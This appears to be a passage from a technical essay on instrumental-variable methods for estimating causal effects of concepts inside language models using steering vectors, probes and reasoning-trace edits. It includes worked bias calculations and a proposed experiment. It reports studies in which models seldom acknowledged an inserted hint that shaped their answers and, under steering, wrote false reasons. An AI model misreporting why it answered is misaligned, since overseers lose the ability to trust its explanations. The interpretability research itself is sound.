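A less direct edit would change a premise. Suppose every prompt gives a shop's opening hours and asks whether the shop is open at six, and a randomly chosen weekday determines the right answer. The model can't copy the answer from the prompt, because the words "true" and "false" do not appear there. However, it could still work out the answer from the weekday by a route that bypasses the activations the probe reads.

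### Steering vectors and their side effects

Instead of adding words, a researcher can add a steering vector to the model's activations at a randomly chosen strength and use that strength as the instrument. But a vector that makes the model represent a statement as more false may also make its answers blunter or more negative.

Suppose a vector raises M by 0.5, the true effect of M on the outcome is 0.4 per unit, and the vector adds 0.1 to the outcome by another route. The outcome then rises by 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the Wald ratio is

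0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

The estimate is 50% larger than the true effect. The bias is d/π, as derived earlier, which here equals 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Doubling the vector's strength doesn't reveal the bias, because the concept then rises by 1 and the outcome by 0.6, which gives the same ratio.

The error can reverse the sign of the estimated direct effect. If confident wording lowers M by 1 and the log odds of a correction by 0.5, the true indirect effect is −0.4 and the true direct effect is −0.1. The researcher would report an indirect effect of −0.6 and a direct effect of +0.1, and would wrongly conclude that confident wording directly makes corrections more likely.

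Steering vectors often have side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards each of about 50 behaviours and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variance in the effects. A vector for falsehood could therefore increase corrections just by making answers longer.

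Side effects are hard to predict from the vectors themselves. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that two behaviours can affect each other in opposite ways. In the smallest Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it cannot predict both results.

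A side effect doesn't always violate the exclusion restriction. If representing a statement as false makes the model elaborate, and elaboration makes a correction more likely, that route is part of M's effect. We cannot tell from Ong and colleagues' scores whether a side effect is such a consequence of M or a separate effect of the vector.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, with prompts and fine-tuning as baselines. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the best kind of prompt without also causing more side effects overall. This is only weak evidence for using prompt edits as instruments, because the comparison measured side effects as losses in qualities such as fluency, knowledge and safety. A prompt can leave all of these intact and still supply the answer directly.

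Steering a model's representation of truth may also change its representation of good and bad. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separated value statements the model supported from those it opposed. Scores along this direction had a correlation of 0.964 with scores along a direction for pleasant and unpleasant words, and 0.995 with scores along a direction for true and false statements about alphabetical order. Steering along it also changed the model's factual answers and led the model to write false reasons for them. If Y is whether the model criticises a claim, a push along this direction could affect Y by changing whether the model represents the claim as bad, as well as whether it represents the claim as false, and a researcher could not tell which one caused the result.

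### Pushes that leave the normal pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can appear to act through a concept while using a part of the network that is normally inactive. Their smallest example has three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit, h₁, equals the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is 0 for every input, and the third carries the input's entire effect on the output. Adding 1 to both h₁ and h₂ raises a probe's reading of h₁ by 1 and the output by 2. The Wald ratio therefore gives h₁ an effect of 2, although its true effect is zero.

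Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched one feed-forward layer for the direction that best transferred the order of the names from one prompt to another. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference, which suggests that the layer does not normally carry this information. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

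A direction can also pass this test. In the residual stream, a direction found by the same search reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The direction still reduced the preference by 127.5% after the part that cannot affect later computation was removed. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this illusion than the inside of a feed-forward layer, so it is the safer place to apply an instrument.

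Parts of a vector that do not affect the output are a problem for the first stage too. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove that, for small pushes, many different vectors produce the same output. One can add to a vector v any vector v₀ that has no effect on the output, but v₀ may still change the score of a probe at the layer where it is added. If v raises the score by 0.5 and the outcome by 0.2, the Wald ratio is 0.4. If v₀ raises the score by another 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.2, although the model's output is the same.

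The experiments are less conclusive than the proof. In two models, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed the measured behaviour very little, which is expected because most random vectors have little effect. The most surprising result is that two sentiment vectors had nearly the same measured effect even though they pointed in roughly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54). This result is informative only if both vectors clearly changed the sentiment compared with no steering.

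Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention produced activations outside their natural range. This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and the third unit is always 0 for natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a class B input changes the answer to A only because it activates the third unit. Natural class A inputs don't use that unit, so the new answer doesn't show that the vector carries the concept.

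In another of their examples, an intervention leaves the answer unchanged in one context but changes it in another, because the new activity affects the answer only in combination with a second signal. A few checks may therefore miss the effect, and a researcher would have to test every context to rule it out.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost no steered state can be produced by a prompt. The possible prompts are countable, while activations in their model vary continuously, so a shifted activation almost certainly matches none that a prompt can produce. This proof alone is not a strong objection to steering as an instrument, because it would apply equally to a shift too small to affect any answer. The distance from the states that prompts can produce and the effect on later layers matter more than whether an exact match exists.

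Text generated later in a response can also counteract the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself, started again and gave a better answer while the steering was still active. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of responses, and no restarts occurred in 7,892 runs without steering.

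If the researcher measures M early and Y at the end, the estimated effect of M includes these recoveries. The problem may be larger than 3.8% suggests, because McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts. It may be smaller with weaker steering, since they chose strengths that made the first attempt poor. A researcher can avoid the problem by computing Y from the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer, before it has written anything.

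### Random noise

A random direction is almost unrelated to any particular concept, so random noise is a weak instrument, even though it seems to avoid the choice of a suspicious vector. If an activation consists of 5,000 numbers, a random push of length 1 typically moves it by only about 1/√5,000 = 0.014 along a given direction. Random pushes would therefore need about 5,000 times as many runs to reach the same first-stage F as pushes of the same length along that direction. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, random directions changed the behaviour scores by only about 0.007, roughly a thirtieth of a typical significant side effect.

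Software records the noise exactly, so the researcher could use only its component along the concept's direction as the instrument. This makes the instrument much stronger, but it also makes it a steering vector with a random strength, which has the same side effects as any other steering vector.

Using the noise in all directions at once is more interesting. Suppose a small push p changes the concept by a·p and changes the outcome by θ(a·p) + c·p, where c describes all the routes that bypass the concept. If the noise has equal variance in every direction, two-stage least squares gives

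θ + (a·c) / (a·a)

in a large sample. The bias is zero if c is perpendicular to a. This is Fu's condition in another form, that direct effects must be uncorrelated with effects on the mediator.

If a and c pointed in unrelated random directions in 5,000 dimensions, and c were ten times as long as a, the bias would typically be modest, about 10/√5,000 = 0.14. But the directions in a trained model are not random. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the directions for "true" and "good" nearly coincide in at least one model. In that case, averaging over any amount of noise would not remove the bias.

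### Random choices in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and random word choices can lead two runs on the same prompt to different conclusions. Let P be the prompt, T the complete reasoning text and Y the answer, with E₁ and E₂ for the random numbers used in choosing the words of each:

T = f(P, E₁)

Y = g(P, T, E₂)

E₁ and E₂ are independent, so once the prompt is known, nothing unmeasured affects both the text and the answer. The model's activations during the reasoning are not hidden confounders, because the prompt and the text determine them. A researcher with the complete text can therefore estimate its effect without an instrument, by comparing runs on the same prompt. This assumes that no other input, such as unrecorded search results, enters the computation.

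A summary of the text can still be confounded. Suppose that M is whether the reasoning concludes that the user's statement is false, and that half of the runs recall a relevant source early on. The reasoning reaches this conclusion in 80% of the runs that recall the source and 20% of the others. The conclusion raises the chance of a correction by 30 percentage points, and the source raises it by another 20 because the model can cite it. Runs that conclude "false" recall the source 80% of the time and the other runs 20%, so comparing them gives

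30 + 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 42

percentage points instead of 30. Recording whether the source appears would solve this case, but a long text has countless other features. The random numbers E₁ are no help as an instrument for M, because they affect the answer through the whole text.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared continuations of the same text instead of using summaries. They took 20 solutions to mathematics problems from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote something else. The earlier text is identical in both sets, so differences in the final answers are effects of the sentence. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that carried out calculations.

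These are total effects, which include everything the sentence leads the model to write later. To isolate direct effects between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured the change in later ones. The two measures had an average correlation of only 0.20. They should differ because total effects include indirect ones, but blocking attention may also disturb the model in unnatural ways.

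A researcher can also insert text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. In two thirds of the 45,000 runs, they inserted a hint into the model's reasoning that it should leave out an item it nearly always named, such as Einstein. The "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason, and the "plausible" hint gave a milder one. The table shows how often the item still appeared in the answer.

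| Model | No hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The experiment clearly shows that text in the reasoning affects the answer, but not how much of the effect passes through a decision in the later reasoning to leave Einstein out. The hint is a strong instrument for that decision and can be randomly assigned, but its words remain visible when the model writes the answer, so they can also affect the answer directly.

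The same hint can also act by different routes depending on where it is placed. In a case study, a model treated the hint as the user's wish when it was in the user's prompt, and as its own decision when it was in the reasoning. These models would also rarely express hatred of humans themselves, so inserting it may have a different effect from reasoning that arises naturally.

Asking the model does not solve the problem. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the extreme hint in only 1.0% to 17.9% of their answers. An outside analyst may also lack the model's complete reasoning text. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their reasoning is not public, and an analyst who sees only a summary of that reasoning faces the confounding described above.

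### A proposed experiment

The following proposed experiment would estimate how much of the effect that a user's confidence has on corrections passes through M. It uses many small pushes because we couldn't detect the side effects of a push if we used only one.

1. Collect 1,000 statements of several types, such as geography, medicine and arithmetic, and put each into a confident and a neutral prompt.
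2. Make 50 pushes from random mixtures of the differences between activations on ordinary prompts. These should be more relevant than pure noise and stay closer to the natural range.
3. Run every prompt without a push, with each push, and with each push reversed. Half the difference between a push and its reverse is a good estimate of the effect of a small change.
4. Apply the pushes to the residual stream. Read M with a probe at a later layer, and take Y from the probabilities of the first answer word.

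This takes 2,000 × 101 = 202,000 runs, each producing only one word. That is realistic, because Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 full answers for each model.

The first stage measures how much each push changes M. Because each prompt serves as its own comparison, differences between prompts cancel, and the F statistic should be much higher than in a trial of the same size. The researcher should choose the strongest pushes using half of the statements and estimate the effects on the other half. Otherwise, some pushes would be chosen only because they looked strong by chance in that sample.

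In the second stage, the researcher plots the pushes as Fu plots groups, and the slope of a line through zero estimates θ. Suppose the true effect is 0.4 and three pushes have different side effects:

| Effect on M | Side effect on Y | Total effect on Y | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The slope through all three points is exactly 0.4 because the side effects cancel. They won't always cancel, but the disagreement between the ratios at least shows that side effects exist. An overidentification test would detect this disagreement, but with so many runs it would probably reject even if the side effects were trivial, so the spread of the ratios is more informative than the p-value.

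Some evidence suggests that different pushes have different side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two methods of steering Llama-3.1-8B to contradict known facts less or more often. One method also reduced a second kind of false answer, while the other increased it. But if every push added 0.2 to the outcome for each unit of M, all three ratios in the table would be 0.6 and the pushes would pass the test. The shared direction for "true" and "good" could produce this result.

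Control prompts could reveal some shared side effects. For example, the researcher could ask the model to copy either "true" or "false" from a list, a task where the truth of the statement is irrelevant. If a push makes "false" more likely in this task, it affects the answer by another route. But passing such a check is only weak evidence that there is no other route. Lu and colleagues found that steering along their direction had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana", yet the direction still combined truth with value.

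Treatment and mediator may interact, so the researcher should estimate θ separately for confident and neutral prompts. They should also multiply θ by the treatment's effect on M within each type of statement before averaging, to avoid the covariance bias described earlier. With 50 pushes, they can estimate a slope for each prompt.

A sensitivity analysis would then assume a shared side effect of s per unit of M and subtract s from the slope. In the earlier failure, the slope was 0.6, confident wording lowered M by 1, and the total effect was −0.5:

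| Assumed side effect s | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 (correct) | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |

The direct effect changes sign at a side effect of s = 0.1, but the indirect effect disappears only at s = 0.6. The researcher could therefore be surer that some of the effect passes through M than about the direct effect of confident wording.

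Before using the method on a large model, the researcher should try it on a network with a known mechanism. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) trained such a network for the indirect-object task and used it to score circuit-finding methods. In its tests on ordinary models, methods trained with labelled examples were best at locating concepts, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons. These results favour a probe trained on labelled statements.

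For the trial run, the researcher would train a small network in which M has a known location and a known effect on the answer, then add a side route of known size. The researcher would overwrite M to find the true indirect effect and compare it with the instrumental estimate. The test network should also contain an interaction between M and the rest of the computation, which most of the compiled programs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined lacked.
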